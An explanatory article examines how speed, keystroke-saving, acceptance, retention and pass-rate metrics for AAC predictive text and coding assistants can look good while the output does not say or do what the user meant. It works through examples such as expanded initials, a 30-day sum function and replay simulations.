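# Efficiency metrics that hide errors of meaning in human-AI assistance

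## What efficiency metrics count and what they leave out

Designers, researchers and buyers use efficiency metrics to judge software that helps people write or program. Some metrics measure effort, such as how fast a user produces text or how many keystrokes prediction saves. Others measure uptake, such as how many suggestions the user accepts and how much of the accepted material is still there later. All of these metrics can be high even when the finished sentence does not express what its writer meant, or the finished program does something its owner did not ask for. The problem is easiest to see in communication aids for people who cannot speak and in coding assistants, because both can offer whole sentences or functions to a user who has typed only a fraction of them.

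### The tools

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices that people use when they cannot rely on speech. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's practice guide, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, includes manual signs, picture boards, letter boards and speech-generating devices, which turn typed or selected text into a voice. People may need AAC because of conditions such as cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that progressively takes away voluntary movement). The guide cites an estimate that about 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC. Someone who cannot use their hands may type with an eye tracker, selecting each letter on an on-screen keyboard by resting their gaze on it. Gaze typists usually produce fewer than ten words per minute, compared with up to 190 for English speech,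 according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024).

Predictive text reduces the number of letters a person has to type. *Evaluating Word Prediction* (Trnka and McCoy, 2008) describes the basic design, in which the system keeps only the vocabulary words that begin with the letters typed so far, ranks them with a language model (a statistical estimate of which words are likely to come next) and offers the top few. Phones show similar suggestions in a strip above the keyboard. Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) built a version resembling an Android phone's for *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*. It shows three suggestions, and pressing the space bar enters the middle one. Autocorrection replaces an apparently misspelled word without waiting for the user to choose.

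Code completion is predictive text for programmers. The programmer types the beginning of a line, or a description in plain English, and the editor shows a proposed continuation in grey. In Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for writing scripts that configure computers, the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or Escape to reject it (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*). Its suggestions usually run to several lines, so one keystroke can insert code that would have taken a hundred or more keystrokes to type.

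A coding agent takes on a larger unit of work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. After the user describes the task, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if something fails. The result often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a maintainer reviews and may merge. When the review begins, the agent may have written several hundred lines that no person has read.

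### Speed, keystrokes and error rates

Words per minute is among the oldest of the measures. The "word" is a convention from the typing competitions of the early 1900s, as MacKenzie (2002), in *A Note on Calculating Text Entry Speed*, recounts: it means any five characters, spaces and punctuation included. If the clock starts when the first character appears, that character took no measured time, and the formula drops it:

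entry speed = (characters − 1) / seconds × 60 / 5

A sentence of 29 characters that takes 35 seconds from first character to last comes to 28/35 × 12, or 9.6 words per minute. Wobbrock (2007) stresses in *Measures of Text Entry Performance* that this calculation uses only the length of the final text and the time. Correcting a mistake takes time and lowers the measured speed, so a typist who leaves mistakes in place can score higher than one who corrects them.

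Keystroke savings compare the actions a user performed with the number that letter-by-letter typing would have needed. The formula in Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, comes from their study of SpeakFaster, a typing system for people with severe motor impairments:

KSR = 1 − Na / Nc

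The keystroke saving rate (KSR) compares Na, the number of actions the user performs to enter a phrase, with Nc, the number of characters in the phrase. Actions include key presses and the clicks that open a correction mode or pick a suggested word. A user who types every letter exactly once scores 0, and one who also goes back to fix mistakes scores below 0, because each backspace adds to Na but not to Nc.

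A SpeakFaster user types only the first letter of each word. A large language model expands the initials into five candidate sentences, using the earlier turns of the conversation as context, and the user clicks a speaker button beside one of them to have a synthetic voice read it. Cai and colleagues give the example "ishpitb", which expands to "I saw him play in the bedroom". Their formula counts 7 key presses for 29 characters and leaves out the click that speaks the phrase, so the saving is 1 − 7/29, or 76%.

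Suppose the user meant this sentence but picked "I saw her play in the bedroom". The initials and length are the same, so the saving is again 76%. If the user took the same time, the words per minute are also the same, but the listener hears about a different person. A third sentence with the same initials, "I saw him play in the backyard", is one character longer, so it scores slightly higher than the other two (76.7% against 75.9%), whichever of the three the user meant.

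Correcting the sentence lowers the score. SpeakFaster lets the user click a nearly correct candidate, click the wrong word in it and choose a replacement that starts with the same letter. For a user who wants "her" but finds only "him" on the list, these three extra actions bring the total to ten and reduce the saving to 66%, compared with 76% if the user leaves "him" uncorrected.

The figure also depends on what counts as an action. Trnka and McCoy include the key that makes the device speak, so the bedroom sentence takes 8 actions instead of the 30 needed to type it letter by letter, a saving of 73%. They warn that researchers often leave such choices implicit, which makes published savings hard to compare. They also write that a system with higher savings will benefit its user more in practice. This is reasonable enough for the word prediction they were studying, because the user has a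 particular text in mind and the predictions only reduce the number of actions needed to enter it. The assumption is much less safe when the software supplies words that the user never spelled, because the result may differ from the sentence the user would have typed letter by letter.

Text-entry researchers also measure accuracy. In *Enhancing the Composition Task in Text Entry Studies*, Gaines, Kristensson and Vertanen (2021) calculate the character error rate by dividing the edit distance between the user's final text and a reference text by the number of characters in the reference. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The word error rate is the same calculation with whole words as the units.

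If the reference sentence is "I saw him play in the bedroom", writing "her" for "him" takes two character substitutions, so the character error rate is 2/29, about 7%, and the word error rate is 1/7, about 14%. Writing "teh" for "the" gives the same two rates. Most readers will correct "teh" without thinking, but nobody who has only the sentence can correct "her". Wobbrock also describes an adjusted entry speed, usually calculated by multiplying words per minute by one minus the uncorrected error rate, which would lower the speed by the same proportion for both sentences.

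### Acceptance and what comes after it

Makers of coding tools rely more on counts of what users do with suggestions. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. GitHub's *Glossary* (2024), a guide for companies that want to measure the effect of the Copilot assistant, counts a partial acceptance the same as a full one. It lists the rate under "engagement", not "quality". GitHub's researchers have checked the rate against developers' own reports of their productivity.

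A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete the code a minute later. Retention is the share of accepted or generated output still present at some later point, such as when the programmer commits the code (saves a version of it to the project's history). In product analytics, retention instead means the share of users who come back. Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter measure called strong acceptance, which requires the user to accept the suggestion, not delete it afterwards, change less than half of it and leave its critical parts alone. In their scripts, the critical part is mainly the name of the module, the component that determines which action the script performs.

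Here is a small case in which all of these come out well. A programmer asks for a function that adds up this month's orders, and the assistant offers:

```python
def total_this_month(orders, today):
    start = today - timedelta(days=30)
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders if o.date >= start)
```

The function runs and has the right name, but it adds up orders from the last 30 days. On 15 March 2026, it counts from 13 February instead of 1 March. A programmer who wanted the calendar month needed `start = today.replace(day=1)` in the second line. Accepting either version takes one press of Tab and adds one to the numerator of the acceptance rate. If nobody notices the difference, the code stays in place unedited, so retention is 100% and the suggestion also meets the conditions for strong acceptance.

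A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The test pass rate is the share of tests that the code passes or, on many benchmarks, the share of tasks for which it passes every test. Companies track a related figure, the CI success rate, which GitHub defines as the successful runs of the automated build-and-test process divided by the attempted runs. A test can expose the 30-day function only if someone chose dates for which the two versions give different results. If every order in the test falls in the current month, both versions pass. Both also pass any test set on the 31st, because thirty days before the 31st is the 1st.

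The merge rate is the number of pull requests merged divided by the number submitted. Each merge is a person's decision, which is presumably why GitHub classifies the rate as a quality measure. The rate doesn't show how closely the maintainer read the change, or whether the maintainer knew which orders the requester wanted to see.

### Errors of meaning

An error of meaning is well-formed output that does not match what the user intended. "I saw her play in the bedroom" is an error of meaning if the user meant "him", and the 30-day function is one if the user meant the calendar month. Both would be correct for a user who meant them, so errors of meaning, unlike most other errors, cannot be identified from the output alone.

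A typing slip is usually visible. A reader of "I saw hin play" can tell that something went wrong and what the writer meant. Expanding initials into a full sentence can hide the slip. If a user hits "k" instead of the final "b" and types "ishpitk", a fluent expansion could be "I saw him play in the kitchen". Although the user made the slip, the sentence is still an error of meaning, because the listener receives a well-formed statement that the user did not intend.

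A crash is easier to recognize as a failure than the error in the 30-day function, which returns a plausible total every time. When a program stops with an error message, people are unlikely to mistake its output for an answer.

Differences of style are harder to judge, because they are also differences between what the user meant and what the software produced. "I saw him playing in the bedroom" fits the same initials as the version with "play", and in most conversations the difference will not matter. Deciding which differences matter takes judgement. Cai and colleagues had speech-language pathologists sort a participant's errors into major ones, which affect the text's meaning or comprehensibility, and minor ones. Counts of edits mix the two together. For example, Ansible Lightspeed writes the full module name `ansible.builtin.debug`, but some users prefer `debug`, which refers to the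 same module. Sahoo and colleagues treat an edited module name as a rejection, so this stylistic edit counts against a suggestion that did what the user wanted. Under the same rule, the suggestion with the unnoticed 30-day window counts as accepted, even though it did not do what the user wanted.

Some requests have no settled intention behind them. Someone who types "this month" may not have considered whether the calendar month or the past 30 days would be more useful, and may decide only after seeing the total. It seems wrong to call the output an error of meaning unless the user would have ruled it out if asked.

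Errors of meaning are hard to log because software records actions. A log can include every key press and click with its time, the suggestions on the screen and the resulting text, but not what the user was trying to say, which is hard to infer from the actions. On a phone keyboard, the space bar both ends a word and accepts the middle suggestion, so a user may accept a suggestion by choice or out of habit. A programmer who deletes an accepted suggestion may have found a mistake in it or may be trying out different prompts, and Sahoo and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Even when the intended text is known, it can be unclear which keystrokes were errors. Wobbrock shows that if a person copying "quickly" typed "qucehkly", four different sets of three errors would explain the result equally well.

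When people compose text freely, researchers don't even have a known target to check it against. Alharbi and colleagues note that earlier studies of everyday typing left out error rates for this reason, and they gave their own participants fixed phrases to copy. Gaines and colleagues describe the alternatives. Participants can retype the intended message on a laptop straight after composing it, or dictate it to the experimenter, but both take up their time. Researchers can instead pay strangers online to correct the text, which takes none of the participants' time. A stranger can fix an obvious typo such as "teh", but has no reason to change a word of "I saw her play in the bedroom", even if the writer meant something else. Someone who reads the 30-day function without the request beside it has little more evidence of what was intended.

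Two ratios would measure the problem directly. The wrong-acceptance share is the share of accepted outputs that contain an error of meaning. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the user notices and does not accept unchanged. These ratios require four counts, but an ordinary usage log supplies only the number of accepted outputs. Obtaining the other three requires knowing what the user meant.

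## How equal acceptance rates can hide different numbers of errors

Suppose that every suggestion an assistant shows is either right or wrong for what the user meant. Let p be the share that are right, h the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and c the catch rate. The accepted suggestions are then the right ones that the user took, ph, plus the wrong ones that the user did not stop, (1 − p)(1 − c):

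acceptance rate = ph + (1 − p)(1 − c)

wrong-acceptance share = (1 − p)(1 − c) / acceptance rate

### Two teams with the same acceptance rate

Team A's assistant is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). The team's programmers accept 90% of the right suggestions (h = 0.9) and catch 80% of the wrong ones (c = 0.8). Team B's assistant is right only 60% of the time. Team B's programmers also accept 90% of the right suggestions but catch only 45% of the wrong ones.

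| Per 1,000 suggestions | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 720 | 540 |
| Right and rejected | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong and accepted | 40 | 220 |
| Wrong and rejected | 160 | 180 |
| Total accepted | 760 | 760 |

Both teams have an acceptance rate of 76%. About 5% of what Team A accepts is wrong, compared with 29% for Team B.

A rising acceptance rate can also mislead, because it can look like an improvement on a dashboard when programmers are catching fewer errors. If Team A's programmers grow less careful and catch 60% of the wrong suggestions instead of 80%, their acceptance rate rises to 80% and their wrong-acceptance share doubles to 10%.

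The most direct way to tell the teams apart is to check a random sample of accepted suggestions against what the programmers meant. A sample of 100 from each team should contain about 5 wrong suggestions for Team A and 29 for Team B. A sample of rejected suggestions would be much less useful, because the teams' rejections contain similar shares of wrong suggestions, 67% for Team A and 75% for Team B.

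Knowing how often each assistant is right also helps, but it gives only a range for each team's wrong-acceptance share. Of every 100 suggestions Team B receives, 60 are right and the team accepts 76, so between 16 and 40 of the accepted suggestions are wrong. That puts Team B's wrong-acceptance share between 21% and 53%. The same reasoning puts Team A's between 0% and 26%, so the two ranges overlap. Calculating the exact shares also requires h.

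These numbers are invented. The arithmetic proves that acceptance rates can be equal while the number of errors differs, but how often this happens depends on the values of p, h and c among real users.

### When checking is worth the time

The catch rate depends partly on how long people spend checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in, so the careless analyst does better when only time is measured.

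Skipping the check can still be a sensible decision. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error (1 − p in the notation above), k the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and L the time it will cost somebody later if it gets through. Each minute at the start of a check has a chance of about q/k of turning up an error, and finding one saves L − R minutes. The minute is worth spending only if q(L − R)/k is more than 1, so checking pays when

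q > k / (L − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, so checking saves time on average whenever the assistant is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. If a missed error took only 30 minutes to deal with, the threshold would be 25%, and a user could reasonably skip checking an assistant that was wrong 20% of the time.

Lijo also derives how long a user should look for errors, assuming that the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially with time. When the assistant's error rate is above the threshold, users who know that rate let errors through at a constant rate equal to the threshold. A better assistant then saves them checking time without reducing the errors that get through. Team A lets through 4 wrong suggestions per 100. If its assistant improved from 80% right to 90% and its programmers kept to the same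 4% threshold, they would check less, catch 60% of the wrong suggestions instead of 80%, and still let through 4 per 100. Their acceptance rate would rise from 76% to 85%. The rate of missed errors stays exactly constant only under the exponential assumption. Lijo found that it drifts with other detection curves.

Users who trust the assistant too much do worse. In the 600-minute example, if the assistant is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and a user believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate, the user saves about 12 minutes of measured time per task. But ten times as many errors get through, and the total time lost, including later repairs, is about 33 minutes per task.

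There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Showing the AI's explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard and checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not when the maze was easy. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones. Mazes differ greatly from programming or conversation, but the results suggest that the catch rate depends on the task and the reward as well as the user. Chatbot users describe something similar. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*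 (2025), 51% of participants said they verify the output selectively, 38% said they always do and 11% said they never do.

The person who skips the check may not be the one who bears the consequences of the error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In their illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Even a worker with an accurate view of the AI can therefore be right, given their own stakes, to check less than the institution would want. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming an agent's changes is rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

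### Knowing compromises and unnoticed errors

For people who type very slowly, correcting an error can take longer than checking for one. In *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, Koester and Arthanat pooled results from 34 people who used scanning keyboards, which highlight keys in turn so that the user can select one by pressing a switch. These users averaged 1.67 words per minute, and the slowest typed 0.51.

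Suppose a carer offers a sandwich, and someone who types 2 words per minute wants to answer "I would rather have soup today." Typing these six words takes three minutes. The device suggests "I would like some soup today", which doesn't imply that the user doesn't want the sandwich. If there is a one in five chance that the carer brings both and the user has to spend another three minutes explaining, accepting the suggestion takes an average of 36 seconds. Accepting is therefore better than typing the sentence, unless the exact wording matters to the user for some other reason.

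The user saw the difference and accepted it, so this shouldn't be counted as the same kind of failure as a sentence the user misread. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) point out that AAC users differ in how they trade speed against accuracy, and that exact wording matters more in some situations than in others. They suggest that researchers record when a user accepts a "close-enough" prediction and when the user feels compelled to edit it. They also suggest that users may accept longer predictions more readily as they tire, so the same person may compromise differently in the morning and the evening.

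The model above treats every wrong suggestion that a user accepts as uncaught, so the 220 that Team B accepted could include some that its programmers knew were imperfect. If they took 150 of them knowingly, say because a rough total was good enough, only 70 are errors that nobody noticed. Easier editing would help people who settle for a near match, while people who miss errors need to see more easily how a suggestion differs from what they meant. The usage log has the same entry in both cases, so researchers have to ask users which it was, preferably soon afterwards.

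Programmers also accept code that they know they haven't fully checked. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers worked on short tasks with GitHub Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought", meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it later. Some programmers did this because they wanted to see the code with syntax colouring first, or to find out where the next few lines would lead. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The average checking time for deferred suggestions was about 3 seconds when the researchers counted only the time before acceptance, and 15 seconds when they included later checking.

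Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend measuring retention instead, for example after ten minutes. This would exclude many suggestions that programmers accepted only to look at, but it would still count suggestions with unnoticed errors, like the 30-day function.

### From measure to target

Designers of coding assistants face a related choice about which suggestions to show at all. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the time a programmer needs to write some code unaided with the expected time if the assistant shows a suggestion. The programmer then spends time checking it, plus either editing time (after accepting) or writing time (after rejecting). Showing the suggestion saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above

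P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejecting − editing time after accepting)

If checking takes 6 seconds, writing takes 40, editing takes 10 and there is no wait, P* is 6/30, or 20%.

The formula counts only the programmer's time at the keyboard and assumes that editing turns the suggestion into what the programmer wanted. A programmer who misses an error spends no time fixing it, so missed errors lower the average editing time and make suggestions look more worthwhile. With no editing at all, P* falls to 15%. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should check an agent's work during a long task, also counts only time and names safety as something to add.

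Mozannar and colleagues could not predict checking time well, so they built a filter that hides suggestions programmers are unlikely to accept. They tested it on logs from 535 programmers. In one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. (The researchers report 45.6% but expect that to be too high; their formula removes too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden.) Programmers would probably have welcomed fewer interruptions, but the remaining suggestions would have had the same errors as before.

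The researchers themselves warn that Goodhart's law applies to the acceptance rate. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Teams A and B differ even though nobody is aiming at a target, so Goodhart's law adds a further problem when somebody tries to raise the rate.

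Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that selecting by a proxy measure can go wrong. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score selects for favourable noise as well as quality. A company that buys the assistant with the highest acceptance rate in a trial will tend to get one that is good but whose testers also happened to be lenient. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, noise accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the mean score.

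The extremal variant occurs when a measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to what it is meant to track no longer holds. Among assistants with acceptance rates between 20% and 40%, a higher rate may well go with better suggestions. At 95%, the likelier explanation may be that users have stopped checking the suggestions. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, users who accept more than 80% of its suggestions must be accepting some errors.

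In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to track. For example, letting the space bar accept a suggestion, as some phone keyboards do, can raise the acceptance rate without making the suggestions more accurate. In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the measure to serve their own goals. If a manager rewards programmers for a high acceptance rate, the programmers can press Tab to accept every suggestion and then delete what they don't want.

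The damage from selecting for acceptance depends on how acceptance differs from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large true differences, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score can mean a worse option. A manager choosing between two products may never encounter this reversal, but developers who train a system on acceptance select among far more outputs, so they are more likely to find ones that users accept by mistake.

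## Simulations that replay text already known

Researchers can take a finished text, treat it as the message somebody wanted to write, and calculate how many actions it would have taken to enter with a particular predictor. Nobody types anything, so the researchers don't have to find out what a user meant. Many of the keystroke savings quoted for communication aids are calculated this way.

### Replaying a sentence

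Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, simulate an on-screen keyboard that offers five words at a time. The calculation works through the finished text as follows:

1. Give the predictor the text entered so far and collect its five suggestions for the current word.
2. If the right word is among them, count one key press, which enters the word and the space after it.
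3. If it isn't, count one key press for the next letter and return to step 1.
4. At the end of the text, compare the total with the number of keystrokes needed without predictions.

They describe the simulated typist as a "hypothetical perfect user" who makes no typing errors, reads every list and selects the right word as soon as it appears.

Suppose the text is "turn the heating off", which has 20 characters. Suppose also that "turn" and "heating" each appear on the list after two letters, while "the" and "off" appear at once. With one press to select each word, the user needs 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 key presses, a saving of 60%. A predictor that offers "off" here will probably offer "on" as well. A person could easily press the wrong one, but the simulated user can't, because the calculation only checks whether "off" is on the list. In the notation used for the two teams of programmers, h and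 c are both 1, so the wrong-acceptance share is zero however poor the predictor is.

Gaines and Vertanen worked on aids in which people write one letter at a time. Most large language models predict chunks of text that can span several letters, and they do badly when a word breaks off in an unusual place. After "yeste", one model gave the letter "r" a probability of less than 0.5%. Their algorithm removes the unfinished word and has the model generate it again from the start, which raises the probability to 99.99%.

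Across five sets of test sentences, the average saving was 59.7% with an older statistical model designed for AAC and 65.2% with the best large language model. For a user who has to look at each key for one second, the researchers estimate that an average spoken-style sentence would take 40 seconds without predictions, 16.0 with the older model and 13.1 with the best large language model.

These times do not include reading the lists. Yang and Kristensson (2023), in *Imperfect Surrogate Users*, use a reading time of 1.2 seconds, taken from research on people with spinal cord injuries. If the user spent that long before every key press, the times would rise from 16.0 and 13.1 seconds to about 35 and 29. The better model would still be 18% faster than the older one, but it would save 11 seconds over typing every letter instead of 27.

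The results also depend on the choice of text. Four of the five test sets contained mostly short, everyday messages, and training the model further on conversations increased the savings on all four. The fifth set came from presentations that a person with ALS had written with a communication aid. On that set, the extra training slightly reduced the savings, from 63.1% to 62.7%.

### Expanding initials

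Before building SpeakFaster and trying it with users, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could expand initials into full text. They used four public collections of dialogue: conversations written by crowdworkers, everyday conversations, film scripts, and conversations about errands such as ordering a pizza. They reduced each line to its initials and asked a model with 64 billion parameters to recover it. They tested only abbreviations of up to ten characters, which covered about 85% of the lines.

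The model generated 128 continuations for each abbreviation. The researchers discarded those that did not fit the initials and kept the five most frequent of the rest. They counted a success if one of the five exactly matched the original line, ignoring capitalization and final punctuation. Given the opening line of a conversation as context, the fine-tuned model succeeded on 74.4% of the crowdworkers' replies, 75.1% of the everyday replies, 62.0% of the errand replies and 48.1% of the film replies. Giving the model the previous line roughly doubled its accuracy compared with no context.

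Cai and colleagues calculated keystroke savings in two ways. If A is the length of the abbreviation and F is the length of the full phrase, an exact expansion saves 1 − A/F. If the right phrase isn't among the five, they assume that the user starts again and types it letter by letter, so the saving is −A/F. Averaged over all phrases, this gives:

saving on all phrases = share expanded exactly − average A/F

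The abbreviations were about a quarter as long as the phrases, so the saving on all phrases is roughly the accuracy minus 25 percentage points. The saving on successes alone is one minus the average A/F for those phrases, which does not include accuracy. A model that could expand only one phrase in a hundred would have much the same saving on successes, as long as that phrase had words of ordinary length.

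For the crowdworkers' conversations, the results were:

| | Opening lines, no context | Replies, with context |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases expanded exactly | about 60% | 74.4% |
| Saving on those phrases | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| Saving on all phrases | 37.1% | 49.0% |

(The 60% follows from the two savings below it.) The paper's headline saving of up to 77% is the 76.8% in the table. It appears in the abstract alongside the accuracy for replies, but it comes from opening lines, where the saving on all phrases was less than half as large. Cai and colleagues report both savings and call the lower one extremely conservative, because a real user could correct a single word or fall back on word prediction instead of retyping everything.

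Exact match also rejects good paraphrases. For the original line "the economy has been stagnant for a while now", the five candidates had "slowing", "sluggish", "strong", "slow" and "suffering" in place of "stagnant". All five count as failures, although "sluggish" would do for most purposes and "strong" means nearly the opposite. Cai and colleagues conclude from near misses like "sluggish" that exact match slightly underestimates how useful the system would be. They also say the main risk of the approach is expansions that misrepresent the speaker, for example about their health.

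### Writing whole replies from keywords

*KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser rule. The user enters a few keywords, and a language model (GPT-2, trained further on about 11,000 conversations) writes complete replies from the keywords, the conversation so far and some sentences about the user. Since the user has not specified every word, a reply is unlikely to be identical to the one in the test data, so the researchers count it as a match if its word error rate is no more than 0.65.

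In the simulation, another language model picks keywords from the original reply. The simulated user enters them one by one and stops when the system produces a matching reply. The saving is about 71% with word prediction for the keywords. The paper's conclusion gives 77% for a version that also displays several alternative replies. If nothing matches after the last keyword, the saving counts as zero, although a real user would have typed the keywords and would still have to write the sentence. The initials system would save about 55% on replies under this rule, instead of 49%.

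A limit of 0.65 allows nearly two-thirds of the words to be wrong. Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to say "I want to eat a burger" and is offered "Can I eat a burger". The word error rate is 0.5, and they suggest the user may consider this a good prediction. That seems plausible in a restaurant, but less so for a patient who needs to ask a nurse what they are allowed to eat. "Turn the heating on" has a word error rate of 0.25 if the user meant "off", and the rate for the sentence about the strong economy is 0.11. Both are within the limit, so the simulation would count their keystrokes as saved.

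Shen and colleagues chose 0.65 because the model's average error rate levelled off around there as the number of keywords increased, and they assumed it could do no better. The threshold therefore reflects what the model can produce, without evidence from users that they would accept such replies. They point out that the choice of threshold matters less when comparing versions of the system, such as with and without the conversation history, because every version is held to the same one.

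They also had two volunteers judge the meaning of 400 generated sentences by comparing them with the original replies and rating them from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The judges agreed closely, and for both, the median rating of the best sentence in each group of four was 4. Many individual sentences got a 1, however, so a user would have to find the good one among the four. These ratings are better evidence about meaning than the word error rate, but the judges could see the right answer and knew that their job was to compare.

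Containing all the keywords does not guarantee that a reply fits the user. In one example from the paper, the user's profile lists hunting and shooting a bow as things they like, and the keywords are "remodel bow hunting". One generated reply uses all three words but says that the user does not have a bow.

### Simulating a range of users

The savings in these replays depend on a particular predictor and a fixed way of using it. In *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models*, Kristensson and Müllners (2021) varied both. They broke a keyboard down into functions, such as predicting a word and selecting a prediction, and assigned numbers to prediction accuracy, the time per key press and the time to read the list. They also assigned numbers to the user's strategy, including how long a word must be before the user considers predictions, how many letters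 the user types before looking at them, and when the user gives up on them. They then calculated the results across a wide range of values, a method they call envelope analysis. They found that predictions made typing faster only if the user typed at least two letters before looking at them.

Kristensson and Müllners stress that they do not aim to predict what real users will do. Later accounts can easily omit such a qualification. Kristensson and other researchers had earlier analysed a system that retrieves stored sentences, and Shen and colleagues describe the result as a theoretical saving of 50–96%, depending on the assumptions. AIhub's *Context-aware sentence retrieval method reduces ‘communication gap’ for nonverbal people* (2020) reported the same range as the share of keystrokes that the method eliminates.

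Yang and Kristensson extended the analysis to a system with both word and sentence predictions. The strategies that relied most on predictions saved the most keystrokes but increased speed only a little. Their simulated AAC user takes 0.6 seconds to press a key, so reading a list of words takes as long as two key presses, and reading sentence predictions takes as long as ten.

They also simulated an imperfect user, who sometimes overlooks a correct prediction, gets interrupted, hits the wrong key or selects an unwanted word or sentence. This user always notices the mistake and corrects it. With no mistakes, the best strategy was 9.6 words per minute faster than letter-by-letter typing. The advantage fell to 7.7 when 10% of actions were wrong and to 1.7 when half were. A wrong selection therefore slows the user down, but the finished sentence is always the one the user wanted.

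The researchers set the model's error rate for a real person by treating the person's final sentence as the intended one and the text they deleted as errors. If someone selects "on" instead of "off" and doesn't notice, "on" becomes part of the assumed goal and the estimated error rate doesn't change.

Eight people without disabilities then typed 100 sentences each on a touchscreen. Six of them used between 8.5% and 103% more keystrokes than they would have needed without predictions. For the participant with the highest saving, the simulation with a perfect user estimated 42% and the one with an imperfect user estimated 22%, but the actual saving was about 13%. These were fast typists with little to gain from predictions, and people who type with their eyes might use predictions more consistently. The results still suggest that assuming an ideal user can greatly overstate savings, even for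 people who enter the right text.

### Why a wrong acceptance cannot occur

A perfect-user simulation, usually taken as an upper limit on performance, is one only for users who insist on the intended text. In the test of initials, a careless user who always picked one of the five candidates would save roughly 77% on opening lines, about the same as the headline figure. The saving would be 37% for a user who retyped every phrase missing from the list. About 40% of the careless user's sentences would differ from the intended ones. Some differences would be harmless, such as "yes" for "yeah", but others would be errors of meaning.

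None of these simulations can estimate how often real users would accept a sentence with the wrong meaning. Their simulated users either insist on the original text or, under KWickChat's looser rule, get credit even for a sentence that means something else. A researcher could program a simulated user to accept some wrong sentences, but would have to study people to learn how often they catch such errors. Scores based on similarity of meaning would separate "sluggish" from "strong" better than counting words does, but they would not show which one a tired user would select.

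Replaying a conversation also hides the consequences of an error. When Cai and colleagues test the third line of a dialogue, the context contains the original second line, even if the model failed to produce it. The other speaker never responds to a wrong sentence, the user never spends several minutes correcting a misunderstanding, and nobody gets tired of waiting. Frisch and colleagues note that success in turn-taking also depends on how quickly the user responds and whether they get a turn at all, which text accuracy does not measure.

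### What replays are good for

The case for simulation is partly ethical. People who rely on an AAC device use it for all their communication, and Shen and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to burden them with a prototype before testing it in other ways. A proper trial might also take months. Experiments with other participants have weaknesses too. *A systematic review and meta analysis of text entry studies* found a median sample of 12 people, low statistical power and signs that researchers tend to publish results only when a new method is faster. A replay can run through thousands of sentences overnight, and another team can repeat it exactly.

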